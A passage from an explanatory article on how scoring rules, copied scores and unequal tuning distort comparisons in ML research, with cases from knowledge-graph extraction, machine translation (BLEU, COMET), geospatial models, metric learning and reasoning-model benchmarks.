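A lenient rule can also hide changes in a system's output. One step in CTIForge replaces different names for the same entity with one standard name. With one language model, the step changed 54 of 1,571 triples, but precision, recall and F1 stayed the same to four decimals. The rule had already treated the old and new names as equal, so these scores can't be used to judge whether the step is useful.

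### Eleven of 45 orderings reversed

Hakim and Song scored ten systems on the same 50 reports under eight protocols to test whether scoring rules change rankings. In 11 of the 45 pairs of systems, which system scored higher depended on the protocol.

Some systems' scores changed a lot with the scoring rule. GraphRAG, a general tool for building knowledge graphs, scored 0.000 under exact match and 0.414 when the rule ignored relations. Its wording for relations almost never matches the annotators'.

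Hakim and Song reused predictions that Huang, Liu and colleagues had released with GRID instead of running the ten systems themselves. Most of the systems ran on the same 4-billion-parameter model. Hakim and Song chose this collection to keep the language model constant, but two systems had received further training and one, KnowGL, used its own released model. These differences do not affect the reversals, because each system's predictions are the same under all eight protocols. However, the scores are weak evidence of how good the systems are with the models their developers intended, and Hakim and Song do not use them for that.

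The count of 11 depends on which protocols and reports are used. Adding a protocol can raise the count but not lower it, while dropping exact match, which works very poorly for systems that word relations freely, might lower it. Hakim and Song call the count a lower bound on what a larger set of reports might show, but more reports could also reduce it. When two systems are nearly equal on 50 reports, chance can put either one ahead under a given rule.

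Scoring rules also reverse rankings in image segmentation, where a system marks the pixels that belong to an object. In *From Formulas to Protocols*, Pang and Zhao (2026) made 300 artificial masks and four predictions for each mask, each with a different flaw. For their baseline score, they kept pixels with confidence above 0.5 and divided the overlap between the predicted and true regions by the area they cover together.

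Lowering the cut-off to 0.25 moved the predictions with low confidence from last place (0.380) to first (0.792) and reversed the order of three of the six pairs. Choosing the best cut-off separately for each image reversed four. Many other changes, including different scoring formulas, reversed none. Pang and Zhao designed the predictions to differ in kind, so these counts do not show how often real systems would change order.

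### Checking the rules against people

Human judgment is an obvious way to choose between scoring rules that disagree. Hakim and Song tested ten mechanical rules on 378 items that three reviewers had checked for GRID: exact match, three rules based on shared words, three embedding thresholds and three thresholds for a model that tests whether one text implies another. The rules agreed with the reviewers on 59.8% to 70.6% of the items. With 378 items, the margin of error is about five points, so the order of the rules means little.

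GRID's own scoring rule uses a language model, GPT-5.4 mini, with written instructions. The model checks whether each predicted triple is supported by the report or equivalent to a gold triple, and whether the predicted graph captures each gold triple. The reviewers agreed with its verdicts on 325 of the 378 items (86.0%).

The published breakdown of these verdicts implies that the reviewers counted 156 items as correct or found and 222 as wrong or missed. A rule that rejected everything would therefore agree with them on 222 / 378 ≈ 58.7% of the items, almost as often as the weakest mechanical rule does. Hakim and Song write that the strict rule misses 40.2% of the matches that people credit. That figure appears to be a share of all 378 items, in which case the rule missed nearly every match.

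Still, the gap between 71% and 86% exaggerates the language model's advantage. The reviewers saw the model's verdict and marked whether they agreed, which probably biased their answers towards it. The mechanical rules were also at a disadvantage, because a predicted triple counted as correct if the report supported it, even if the annotators had left it out. A rule that only compares predictions with gold triples cannot detect this. Hakim and Song acknowledge that incomplete annotations explain part of the disagreement. A fairer test would ask people whether pairs of triples match, without showing them any verdict.

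### Language models as judges in other settings

Laskar, Jahan and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Automatic Evaluation of Large Language Models (LLMs) in Biomedical Relation Extraction*, tested eight small or inexpensive language models as judges on three datasets. Only GPT-4o-mini was right more than half the time on any dataset. It did so on two of them, and its best result was 59%.

This result is less bad than it looks next to GRID's 86%, because the two figures measure different things. Laskar and colleagues had the judge count all the relations in a system's answer and the correct ones, and the judge agreed with the human annotation only if both counts matched. If a judge is right about each relation 86% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets every relation right in a five-relation answer only 0.86⁵ ≈ 47% of the time.

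Gemini 1.5 Flash also judged answers more accurately when GPT-4-Turbo listed its relations in a structured format instead of free text. Its accuracy rose from 48.4% to 70.2% on a dataset of chemicals and diseases, but only from 39.3% to 44.0% on a dataset of drug interactions.

In newer results, agreement between judges and people varies with the task. In *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction* (2026), a judge of extracted facts matched the human label in 85% of the cases where two annotators agreed. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) tested three judges on whether two records describe the same entity. Their scores correlated strongly with human scores overall (0.86 to 0.92). But when the prompt exposed labels, the correlation was only 0.23 to 0.41 on true matches and 0.78 to 0.87 on non-matches. A high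 overall correlation can therefore hide poor judgment on true matches, which an F1 score has to count.

A judge is also harder to preserve than a mechanical rule. Hakim and Song count GRID's judge among the five rules that can be reimplemented, because the GRID paper gives the judge's instructions. But Laskar and colleagues note that companies keep updating closed models, so later researchers may be unable to rerun the same judge.

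### Metrics built on one system's own schema

Some metrics check whether a system's output is well formed, which requires no gold triples. CTIForge has 14 entity types, 12 relations and a table of the types that each relation may connect. For example, only malware, a file or a tool can be the object of "delivers". CTIForge checks its triples against this table before it outputs them, and rejects or repairs many that do not fit.

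Under this table, 83.7% of CTIForge's triples are valid, compared with 56.0% of CTINexus's. The comparison is circular because CTIForge filters its output with the same table that defines the score. CTINexus uses a different schema, so its triples can fail the check even when the facts are right, for example if it classifies a delivered program as software instead of malware.

Hakim and Song therefore call a metric comparative only if it does not depend on any participant's schema. They also scored both systems against STIX 2.1, a public standard for exchanging threat data that neither system enforces. On this check, 70.5% of CTIForge's relations complied, compared with 57.3% of CTINexus's, so CTIForge's lead shrank from 27.7 points to 13.2. The comparison is still uneven, because the check covered 78% of CTIForge's output but only 37% of CTINexus's.

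Hakim and Song also measure the share of triples that come with a supporting sentence from the report. CTIForge scores 100% and CTINexus 0%. They classify this metric as independent of either schema, but CTIForge's output format requires such a sentence and CTINexus's has no place for one. A buyer can conclude from the scores that CTIForge's triples are easier to check, but not that CTIForge extracts facts more accurately.

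## Copied scores: machine translation and satellite-image models

Hakim and Song could score ten systems under eight rules because they had the systems' predictions. A researcher who copies a score from an earlier paper has only the number and cannot re-score the system. Many translation researchers came to copy scores, and developers of satellite-image models do so too.

### How BLEU counts shared words

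A sentence has many good translations, so researchers compare a system's output with a reference, which is a translation written by a person. BLEU, the metric that Papineni and colleagues introduced in 2002, measures how many word sequences the two texts share. For each length from one to four words, a program computes the share of the output's sequences that also occur in the reference. This gives four precisions, p₁ to p₄. Each sequence earns credit at most as often as it occurs in the reference, so a system cannot raise its score by repeating "the". BLEU then takes the geometric mean:

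BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP is the brevity penalty, which lowers the score if the output is shorter than the reference and otherwise equals 1. Papers usually multiply the result by 100.

Before counting, the program has to split the text into units, a step called tokenization. Suppose the reference is "The airline matched the move, a spokesman said." and a system writes "its spokesman" instead of "a spokesman". If the program splits only at spaces, each text has eight units, including "move," and "said." with their punctuation attached. If it also separates punctuation, each text has ten.

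| Tokenization | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split only at spaces | 7/8 | 5/7 | 3/6 | 2/5 | 59.5 |
| Punctuation separated | 9/10 | 7/9 | 5/8 | 3/7 | 65.8 |

The translation is the same, but the second score is 6.3 points higher because the comma and the full stop now count as extra matches. Letter case also affects the score. If the system had written "The Airline", the second score would fall to 39.3, but lowercasing both texts first would return it to 65.8. These effects are smaller in practice because researchers compute BLEU over a whole test set.

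### One translation, several scores

Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, measured these effects on real translations. He took one system's output for 12 language directions from the 2017 WMT, an annual translation competition, and scored it in several ways. One used a common tokenizer, another also split compounds such as "rich-text", and a third used WMT's official script, which does its own tokenization.

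Scores for identical translations differed by 0.5 to 1.8 points, with an average of about 1.0. For German to English, the official script gave 33.0 and the common tokenizer gave 31.2. For English to Russian, the official script gave the lower score, 32.0 against 33.3, so here too no fixed correction would work. Ignoring case added about another point for translations into English.

Some other settings had larger effects. The English–Finnish test set has two references, and the same output scored 22.04 with one and 25.25 with both. Post also simulated a mistake that was easy to make at the time, when many systems replaced rare words with a placeholder to keep their vocabulary small. If researchers did the same to the reference, its placeholders would match those in the output, and the English–Finnish score would rise from 22.2 to 25.4. Post noticed the general problem partly because an early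 version of his own workflow had preprocessed the reference, which changed his scores by half a point.

Even the name of the test set could be ambiguous, because the English–German part of WMT 2014 exists in two versions, of 2,737 and 3,004 sentences, and many researchers did not know this. Post then tried to find out how seven well-known papers had computed BLEU, but could not be sure for four of them, including the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

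His remedy was a program called SacreBLEU. It downloads the references itself, so users never handle them, and applies WMT's tokenization to both texts. It also prints a short string that records the language pair, test set, number of references, treatment of case, tokenization and software version. Scores with the same string are comparable. Post pointed to sentence-parsing researchers, who had compared scores safely for almost thirty years because they all used one scoring program and one file of settings.

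### How common copying became

*Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) reviews 769 papers from the main language-processing conferences between 2010 and 2020, of which 98.8% used BLEU. Few papers before 2015 compared their results with copied scores, but nearly 40% did so in 2019 and 2020, and some of those papers did not use SacreBLEU.

Marie and colleagues also re-scored two systems from WMT 2020 after common processing steps. These are the BLEU scores:

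| Processing of output and reference | Japanese to English | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5 | 36.6 |
| Lower case | 26.9 | 38.2 |
| Tokenized before scoring | 26.7 | 37.1 |
| Tokenized finely, punctuation standardized | 27.8 | 39.5 |

The Japanese–English system in the table came second in BLEU, behind a system that scored 26.6. A paper that copied the 26.6 but reported 27.8 for the second-place system would reverse their order.

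Copying can also hide differences in training data. Translation researchers often discard long sentence pairs before training and seldom mention it. When Marie and colleagues lowered the maximum length from 120 to 60 units, their English–German system's score fell from 30.9 to 26.6. They also checked whether papers with copied scores had compared systems that used the same data, prepared the same way. In 2019 and 2020, 38.5% of papers drew conclusions from systems with different data. If this is a share of all papers, like the nearly 40% for copying, almost every paper that copied a score also had this problem.

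Researchers also cannot run a statistical significance test against a copied score, because the usual tests resample sentences from both systems' outputs. In 2019 and 2020, 38 papers (17.4%) each relied on BLEU alone, copied scores, did not use SacreBLEU, ran no significance test, and compared systems with different data. These papers' conclusions may still be right, as Marie and colleagues acknowledge, but their experiments cannot support them.

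### From BLEU to COMET

SacreBLEU has since become the usual tool. *TensorBLEU* (2025), which proposes a faster way to compute BLEU during training, treats SacreBLEU as the standard for final published scores. In *LLM-FACETS*, Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) still cite Post's finding as a reason to check metric code, and they compared their auditing tool's implementations of 18 metrics with those in established libraries.

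Many translation researchers have moved to COMET, a neural network trained to predict human ratings of translations. It usually takes the source sentence, the translation and a reference as input. Its scores agree with human judgment much better than BLEU's, but they also depend on settings that papers may leave out.

In *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) scored one system's translations with the same COMET model under two software versions. A user who installs COMET under the outdated Python 3.7 gets the old version, even when asking for the latest. On a scale of 0 to 1, the old version gave 0.796 for English to German and the new one gave 0.837. For English to Chinese, the old version gave the higher score, 0.911 against 0.862.

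A setting can also raise scores while making them less informative. Zouhar and colleagues stored COMET's weights as 8-bit integers, which makes it run faster on a CPU. The English–German score rose from 0.822 to 0.852, but COMET agreed with human rankings on only 38.5% of system pairs, down from 88.5%. Zouhar and colleagues also found papers that did not make clear which COMET model they had used. Their program sacreCOMET, named after SacreBLEU, produces a string that records the model and software.

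### Satellite images: one model, two very different scores

A geospatial foundation model is a neural network pretrained on large collections of satellite or aerial images so that others can adapt it to tasks such as mapping crops or floods. Testing such a model on a benchmark usually involves further training. Researchers can fine-tune the whole model, or freeze it and train only a small part on top. For classifying images, this part may be a single layer called a linear probe. For segmentation, which labels every pixel, it is usually a larger network called a decoder. A shared scoring script like SacreBLEU would therefore not be enough to make scores comparable, because two teams can train different decoders on the same model.

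In *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models*, Corley, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) collected 11,488 results from 152 papers published between 2019 and 2025. They grouped results with the same model, benchmark, metric, share of training data and type of protocol, such as fine-tuning or linear probe. Of these combinations, 252 appeared in two or more papers. For each of the 252, they computed the spread, the highest reported score minus the lowest.

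The median spread was only 0.1 points, but 47 combinations (18.7%) had a spread of at least 5 points, 18 (7.1%) of at least 10, and 6 of more than 20. The result was similar for papers from major journals and conferences alone, where 19.8% of the combinations had a spread of at least 5 points.

Random variation between training runs is too small to explain the large gaps. A later study, *geo-eval-harness* (Lehmann, Robinson et al., 2026), trained each segmentation decoder three times, and the standard deviation of the scores was typically 0.4 points and seldom above 1.2. The gaps are also large compared with the gains that papers report. *Can Generative Geospatial Diffusion Models Excel as Discriminative Geospatial Foundation Models?* (Jia, Marsocci et al., 2025), for example, reported segmentation gains of up to 5.7 points over the best existing models.

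The second-largest gap is between scores reported for CROMA, a model pretrained on radar and optical images, on m-cashew-plantation, a benchmark whose pixels belong to seven classes. The metric is mean intersection over union (mIoU), the overlap score that Pang and Zhao used for image masks, averaged over the classes. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2024) reported 30.1 in *Neural Plasticity-Inspired Multimodal Foundation Model for Earth Observation*, while Jia and colleagues reported 62.2.

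Xiong and colleagues had developed a rival model, DOFA, which Jia and colleagues also tested. The two papers disagree about which model is better:

| | Xiong and colleagues | Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| CROMA | 30.1 | 62.2 |
| DOFA | 48.3 (smaller version), 53.8 (larger version) | 53.9 |
| Network with random weights | 32.4 | |
| Decoder | UPerNet | UPerNet |
| Passes over the training data | 20 | 60 |

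CROMA is at least 18 points behind DOFA in one paper and 8 points ahead in the other.

### What could explain the CROMA gap

Corley and colleagues suggest that such gaps can arise when authors copy a number without noticing that the source used a different test split, set of classes or selection of colour bands, or when they rerun a model with less tuning than its developers gave it. For CROMA, Corley and colleagues suspect that the decoders differed, because the papers do not describe them well enough.

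Copying probably does not explain these two scores. Xiong and colleagues say they trained all models in their comparison for 20 passes over the data, and Jia and colleagues say in their supplement that they trained all of theirs for 60, so both groups appear to have run CROMA themselves. Both took the dataset from GEO-Bench, a collection with fixed splits. A different class set would probably have changed DOFA's score too, but DOFA scored 53.9 in the second paper, within 6 points of either version in the first.

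Weak tuning is a more plausible explanation. Jia and colleagues trained three times as long and varied the training images with random flips and colour changes. Xiong and colleagues present DOFA's faster learning on most datasets as a strength, but it also means that a short training schedule favours DOFA. Their score for CROMA is lower than the one for a network with random weights, which suggests that CROMA's decoder had not finished learning or that something went wrong in the run. When Lehmann and colleagues changed the length of training, the learning rate and its schedule, the average score hardly moved, but scores for some combinations of model and dataset changed by up to 11.1 points, about a third of the CROMA gap.

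Different decoders look like a weaker explanation. Xiong and colleagues report using UPerNet, a common segmentation decoder, for all the frozen models, and Corley and colleagues note that Jia and colleagues used it too. The two versions could still differ in details such as which layers of the model feed the decoder. But when Lehmann and colleagues replaced UPerNet with another popular decoder, UNet, scores fell by only 0.4 points on average. In a separate test, a decoder with a single linear layer scored 3.9 points below a multi-layer one.

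How the input images are prepared can change a score by as much as the CROMA gap. Models expect pixel values on a particular scale, and Lehmann and colleagues found that switching between two reasonable ways of normalizing them changed scores by up to 37.5 points, though by only 1.8 on average. They also cite an earlier study by Corley and colleagues, in which resizing and normalizing the images raised accuracy on one classification dataset by 32 points. This step is easy to get wrong. When developers of several models reviewed Lehmann and colleagues' code, they found problems with how it prepared images or extracted features. Still, CROMA scored highest of all the frozen models on another dataset in the paper by Xiong and colleagues, so they probably did not mishandle its inputs everywhere.

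The evidence suggests that the cause is specific to CROMA in the first paper, most likely too little training or a problem with its inputs on this dataset. Corley and colleagues compared published numbers and did not rerun the model. Running CROMA under both recipes and changing one choice at a time, as Seeberger and colleagues did for multimedia events, could settle the question.

### Agreement or copying

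Papers usually report almost the same score for the same combination, with a median spread of 0.1 points. This agreement is less reassuring if one paper copied its score from another, or if both copied it from a third.

A rough calculation suggests that copying is common. Lehmann and colleagues found that segmentation scores typically vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. If two teams independently trained the same model with that much variation, their scores, rounded to one decimal, would be within 0.1 of each other only about one time in five. In the audit, at least half of the combinations were that close, even though some had more than two papers, which tends to widen the spread.

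One weakness of the calculation is that close agreement could be genuine on protocols that leave little to chance. A nearest-neighbour test, which labels an image by finding the most similar training images, gives the same result every time on the same inputs, and a linear probe can come close to this. The audit's median combines these protocols with fine-tuning.

If many of the matching scores are copies, the share of large gaps understates how often independent measurements disagree. For example, if half of the 252 combinations contained only one measurement and its copies, the 47 large gaps would all be among the other 126, a share of 37% instead of 19%.

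Some of the largest gaps between reported scores show how copying hides the evaluation protocol. For Scale-MAE, another satellite model, seven papers reported fine-tuned accuracy on NWPU-RESISC45, a set of aerial photographs, with scores ranging from 78.0 to 95.7. The same score appears in several papers, but Corley and colleagues point out that this does not mean each team repeated the experiment. In the paper with the lowest score, it is unclear whether the whole model was fine-tuned or part of it stayed frozen.

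A copied score can belong to a different model from the one it is listed under. A 2023 paper by Mendieta and colleagues lists a baseline called ResNet-50 in a test of finding changes between satellite images, but its scores match those an earlier paper reported for ResNet-18, a smaller network. Corley and colleagues could not determine which network had produced them. In another case, two papers report the same score, 25.1, for a model called Satlas on m-cashew-plantation, and neither makes clear which decoder it came from. Jia and colleagues reported 49.1.

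Researchers often have little choice but to copy scores. Of the 152 papers, 59 (39%) released no model weights, so anyone who wants to rerun those models has to repeat the pretraining, although 29 of the 59 did release code. Comparisons are also scarce because the papers used 401 different benchmarks, and 35% of the papers that reported benchmark results used none of the ten most common ones.

### How reliable the audit is

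Corley and colleagues used the language models Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5 Codex to extract the results and other details from the papers. A second pass flagged disagreements, and one of the researchers checked these against the papers.

Five people then checked the details extracted from 37 randomly chosen papers, including one result from each, and agreed with 89.3% of the entries. Like the reviewers in the knowledge-graph study, they saw the answers they were judging, which probably raised their agreement.

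The annotators agreed least about the results. A majority accepted the sampled result in 30 of 35 cases (ties excluded), and any two annotators gave the same verdict only 68% of the time. They mostly disputed the type of protocol or the share of training data, and seldom the score itself. These labels matter because Corley and colleagues used them to decide which results belong together. If the software labels a fine-tuned result as a linear probe, it can create a gap between two papers that never ran the same test. A wrong label can also separate two results that should have been compared.

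Some of the 47 gaps may therefore be errors in the audit. The ten largest are less likely to be, since Corley and colleagues list the papers and scores for each and describe what the papers leave out. The audit's labels are also broad. It lists CROMA's scores on m-cashew-plantation under "linear" protocols, although both papers trained a UPerNet decoder with many layers. Corley and colleagues say that the gaps do not prove failed replications, because nobody has shown that the recipes match. Anthony Fuller, one of Corley's colleagues on the audit, developed CROMA, but anyone can check the two published scores.

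### New designs trained on new data

Even a perfectly matched test would not show why one model beats another. Many papers introduce a new network design or training method together with a new collection of pretraining images, so a higher score could come from any of these. Taillé and colleagues found the same problem in relation extraction, where new architectures were introduced alongside pretrained language models.

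Corley and colleagues found 126 papers that name their pretraining datasets. Of these, 94 (75%) used a combination that no other paper used. The most popular single dataset, MillionAID, appears in only nine papers. Corley and colleagues recommend that a paper claiming a better design include at least one comparison in which the pretraining data stay fixed, even if that comparison is much smaller than the main experiment. They do not ask everyone to use the same images.

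Lehmann and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the audit, later built shared software that prepares images, trains the added parts and scores the results in the same way for every model. They used it to test 100 models on 20 datasets. Models pretrained on ordinary photographs matched or beat specialized ones on high-resolution colour images. The specialized models did better when the task used additional bands, such as infrared. Among the ten best classification models, the 95% confidence intervals for a pair of models on the same dataset overlapped 73% of the time, which would make many claims about the best model hard to support from a single benchmark.

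The software tests every model the same way, but each model keeps the pretraining its developers chose. Two versions of DINOv3, a general vision model, come close to the control that Corley and colleagues ask for. They have the same network design, but one was pretrained on web images and the other on satellite images. Their average scores are nearly the same, at 64.5 and 64.2 for segmentation and 76.8 and 76.7 for classifying colour images.

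The averages include differences in both directions. The web version scored 4.0 points higher on NWPU-RESISC45, while the satellite version scored 1.8 points higher on BigEarthNet, a collection of Sentinel-2 satellite images. On four classification datasets, with all available bands as input, the satellite version averaged 3.2 points higher. The choice of pretraining images alone can therefore change a score by several points, about as much as many papers claim for a new design.

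## Unequal training: image retrieval and reasoning models

A comparison can be unfair even when both systems are scored on the same test by the same rule. A new method may start from a stronger pretrained network or use more training data than the method it is compared with. Its developers may also try more settings, or train it several times and report the best run. Earlier sections described the first two advantages, in the BERT results for relation extraction and the pretraining images of satellite models. Extra settings and runs are harder to notice because a results table usually lists only the best result.

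### The best of twenty attempts

Before training starts, researchers choose many settings, called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the network. Tuning means trying several combinations and keeping the best. A number called the random seed sets the network's starting weights and the order of the training examples, so two runs that differ only in their seed end with different scores.

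Let F(v) be the probability that one attempt scores v or less. The best of n independent attempts scores v or less only if all of them do, so

P(best of n ≤ v) = F(v)ⁿ

This probability shrinks as n grows, so the expected best score rises. If scores follow a normal distribution, the expected best lies above the average by this many standard deviations:

| Attempts | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
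|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected lead over the average | 0 | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.25 | 2.51 |

If scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, chance alone puts the best of 20 attempts about 1.9 points above the average. A team that tries 50 settings for its own method and 5 for an equally good baseline can expect to lead by about 1.1 points.

The source of the variation determines how much of this lead is real. If the settings matter, the best of 20 is a better system, but the baseline would also have improved with 20 attempts. If the attempts differ only by luck on the development set, the lead disappears when the team scores the winner on new test data. If the team picks the winner on the test set itself, the published score includes the whole lead. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) calls this the winner's curse.

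### Reporting a score together with its budget

Dodge, Card and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed that papers report the expected best development score for every number of attempts up to the number they made. This needs no extra experiments. A team that has tried B random settings can estimate F(v) as the share of its B scores that are v or less, and then calculate

expected best of n ≈ Σ v × (F(v)ⁿ − F(v⁻)ⁿ)

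where the sum runs over the observed scores and F(v⁻) is the share below v.

They tested this on a task of sorting film-review sentences into five classes by sentiment, with 50 random settings per model. Logistic regression, a simple classifier, had a higher expected score than a neural network for budgets of up to about 10 attempts, and a lower one beyond that. In another experiment, the best of three ways to represent words depended on the time available. The simplest was best below two hours, another between about six hours and a day, and the third at ten days. They also found that none of 50 randomly chosen conference papers from 2018 reported everything that they recommend reporting.

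Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) prove in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that the formula's estimates are too low on average. Suppose a team has made two attempts, scoring 60 and 62, and wants the expected best of two. The formula treats the attempts as draws with replacement, so it assumes a 1/4 chance of drawing the 60 twice and gives 61.5. Their alternative averages the maximum over all sets of n different attempts, which here gives 62. In one of their simulations with 25 attempts, the original formula ranked the worse of two networks first for budgets of 20 to 25. The bias is largest when the budget n is close to the number of attempts B, so a team can also reduce it by making more attempts than the budgets it reports.

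### An old network beats its successors

*On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) was an early warning about unequal training. It compared three kinds of recurrent network, a type of model that reads text one word at a time. The LSTM dates from 1997, while the recurrent highway network (RHN) and the NAS cell, which an automated search had designed, were new. All three had the same number of parameters and the same automatic tuner, which needed about 1,500 attempts for one of the LSTMs. The table shows their perplexity on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better.

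| | Published, 24–28 million parameters | Retuned, 24 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| RHN | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS cell | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The LSTM went from last place to first. Different seeds changed scores by about 0.4, and Melis and colleagues consider a gap of 1.0 reliable, so the LSTM's lead over the NAS cell is small but probably real. The RHN improved much less, which they attribute to extensive earlier tuning by its developers. They call such tuning nearly unavoidable, since developing a method involves trying many versions of it.

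Melis and colleagues could not rule out that their setup favoured LSTMs. However, another group, working independently at the same time, reached 57.3 with an LSTM, which supports Melis and colleagues' view that the published LSTM scores were too weak. The result was less clear on a third dataset, Enwik8, where the retuned LSTM and RHN were practically tied and the best published RHN beat both. Melis and colleagues had trained for only about a tenth as long as the RHN's developers.

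### Image retrieval: thirteen years of progress, rerun

Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, found the same problem on a larger scale in metric learning, where researchers train a network to give images of the same class similar embeddings (lists of numbers). A search program can then find pictures of the same bird species or car model by looking for the nearest embeddings. Most papers proposed a new loss function, the formula that measures the network's error during training. One of the oldest, the contrastive loss, pulls pairs of images from the same class together and pushes other pairs apart. The triplet loss compares an image with one from its own class and one from another.

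Many papers reported more than double the accuracy of the contrastive loss. But they had changed several other things besides the loss:

- *Network.* Papers started from different networks, all pretrained on ImageNet. Before any metric learning, one called ResNet50 found a bird of the right species first 48.7% of the time and GoogleNet 41.1%. A widely cited 2017 paper used ResNet50 and compared its results with methods that used GoogleNet.
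- *Embedding size.* Longer embeddings raise accuracy, and papers used different lengths.
- *Image augmentation.* Most papers described simple random cropping of the training images, but the code for some used a more elaborate method that also varied the size and shape of the crop.
- *Optimizer and undocumented details.* Papers used different algorithms for updating the network. One 2019 paper's code froze some of the network's parameters, which according to a comment in the code added 2 points on the bird dataset. The paper did not mention it.
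- *Test data.* Most papers had no development set. Their authors checked accuracy on the test set during training and reported the best value.

The baselines were also weak. Some of the low scores for the older losses seem to come from a 2016 paper whose code used only N/2 pairs from each batch of N training images, or 16 of the 496 possible pairs in a batch of 32. The code also set the triplet loss's margin, which controls how far apart the classes should be, to 1, although the best value tends to be about 0.1. Most later papers reused the low scores instead of reporting new runs of the older losses.

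Musgrave and colleagues reran 13 losses, one of them also with an added method for choosing training pairs. They used the same pretrained network, embedding size, batch size, augmentation and optimizer for every loss. For each loss, an automatic tuner tried 50 settings using only the training classes, and they then trained ten times with the best one. These are some of the results for precision at 1, the share of test images whose nearest neighbour is of the same class. Each score combines the embeddings of four networks, and the 95% confidence intervals are about ±0.5 points or less.

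| Loss | Birds (CUB200) | Cars (Cars196) | Products (SOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained network) | 51.1 | 46.9 | 50.7 |
| Contrastive (2006) | 68.1 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Triplet (2006) | 64.2 | 79.1 | 72.7 |
| ProxyNCA (2017) | 65.7 | 83.6 | 75.9 |
| CosFace (2018) | 67.3 | 85.5 | 75.8 |
| ArcFace (2019) | 67.5 | 85.4 | 76.2 |
| SoftTriple (2019) | 67.3 | 84.5 | 76.1 |
| FastAP (2019) | 63.2 | 78.5 | 72.6 |

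No newer loss beat the contrastive loss on birds. On cars and products, the best newer loss beat it by 4.6% and 4.2% in relative terms, a small fraction of the gains that papers had claimed. These leads of three to four points are well outside the confidence intervals, so some newer losses are better on those two datasets. Musgrave and colleagues describe the trend as relatively flat, which is fair only for birds.

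Later papers have adopted parts of this design. *Realigned Softmax Warping for Deep Metric Learning* (2024) reran several rival losses with 50 tuning attempts and ten final runs each. *Potential Field Based Deep Metric Learning* (2024) used the fixed optimization settings and reported gains of 7.4% on cars and 4.8% on birds over MultiSimilarity, a 2019 loss that it describes as the previous best pair-based loss. But on birds, with the same short embeddings, Musgrave and colleagues had measured 57.6 for MultiSimilarity and 59.7 for the contrastive loss, which is also pair-based. If the 4.8% means percentage points and is measured against their MultiSimilarity score, the gain over the contrastive loss is only 2.7 points.

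### How much tuning on the test set matters

Musgrave and colleagues did not measure how much of the claimed progress came from tuning on test data. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, studied the effect of such tuning in image and text classification by training 36,000 models. On each of five datasets, they tuned eight networks with 30 random settings, and repeated this 30 times with different data splits. They then picked the best setting in two ways, by its score on separate validation data and by its test score.

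Selecting on the test set raised average accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and by 0.2 to 2.8 points on the other four datasets. When only one network had this advantage, it overtook at least one other network in 18 of 40 cases. When all eight had it, a network overtook another in 2 of 40 cases, and both times the gap between their scores was smaller than the variation between runs. The best network on each dataset did not change.

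So tuning on the test set does little harm to a ranking if everyone does it equally. In metric learning, where most papers did it, weak baselines and different networks probably distorted the rankings more. This is uncertain because Fregonara and colleagues chose settings at random, whereas researchers who adjust a method by hand learn from each test score and may overfit more. The number of attempts also differs between papers.

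### Reasoning models and the 30-question exam

After DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, many groups tried to improve small models with reinforcement learning (RL). In this method, the model writes many answers to a problem, a program checks which final answers are right, and the model is then trained to make the successful answers more likely. Papers often measured progress on the AIME, an American school mathematics contest with 30 problems a year, using pass@1, the average share of problems that a model solves in a single attempt.

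Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, showed how unstable such scores are. One more correct answer on the AIME adds 3.3 points. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same model's score varies from run to run. The 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1-Distill averaged 28.7 on the 2024 AIME, with a standard deviation of 4.8 between runs. By the table of expected leads above, the best of 20 runs would score about 37.7, which is higher than the average of any model in the study that other groups had trained from it with RL.

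Evaluation settings also affected scores. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, shifted scores by up to 15 points. Running the same model on a different computing cluster changed its AIME score by up to 8 points. One model scored 22.2 with one evaluation program and 17.7 with another, while R1-Distill scored 26.6 with both.

Hochlehnert and colleagues then evaluated all the models with the same software and type of hardware, a suitable temperature for each, and ten runs on the small tests. These are average scores for R1-Distill and some of the RL models trained from it:

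| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill (no RL) | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 | 22.7 | 84.1 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 | 24.7 | 84.2 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 | 24.0 | 86.6 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 27.0 | 87.9 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but these gains almost entirely disappeared. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that only DeepScaleR made robust, significant gains.

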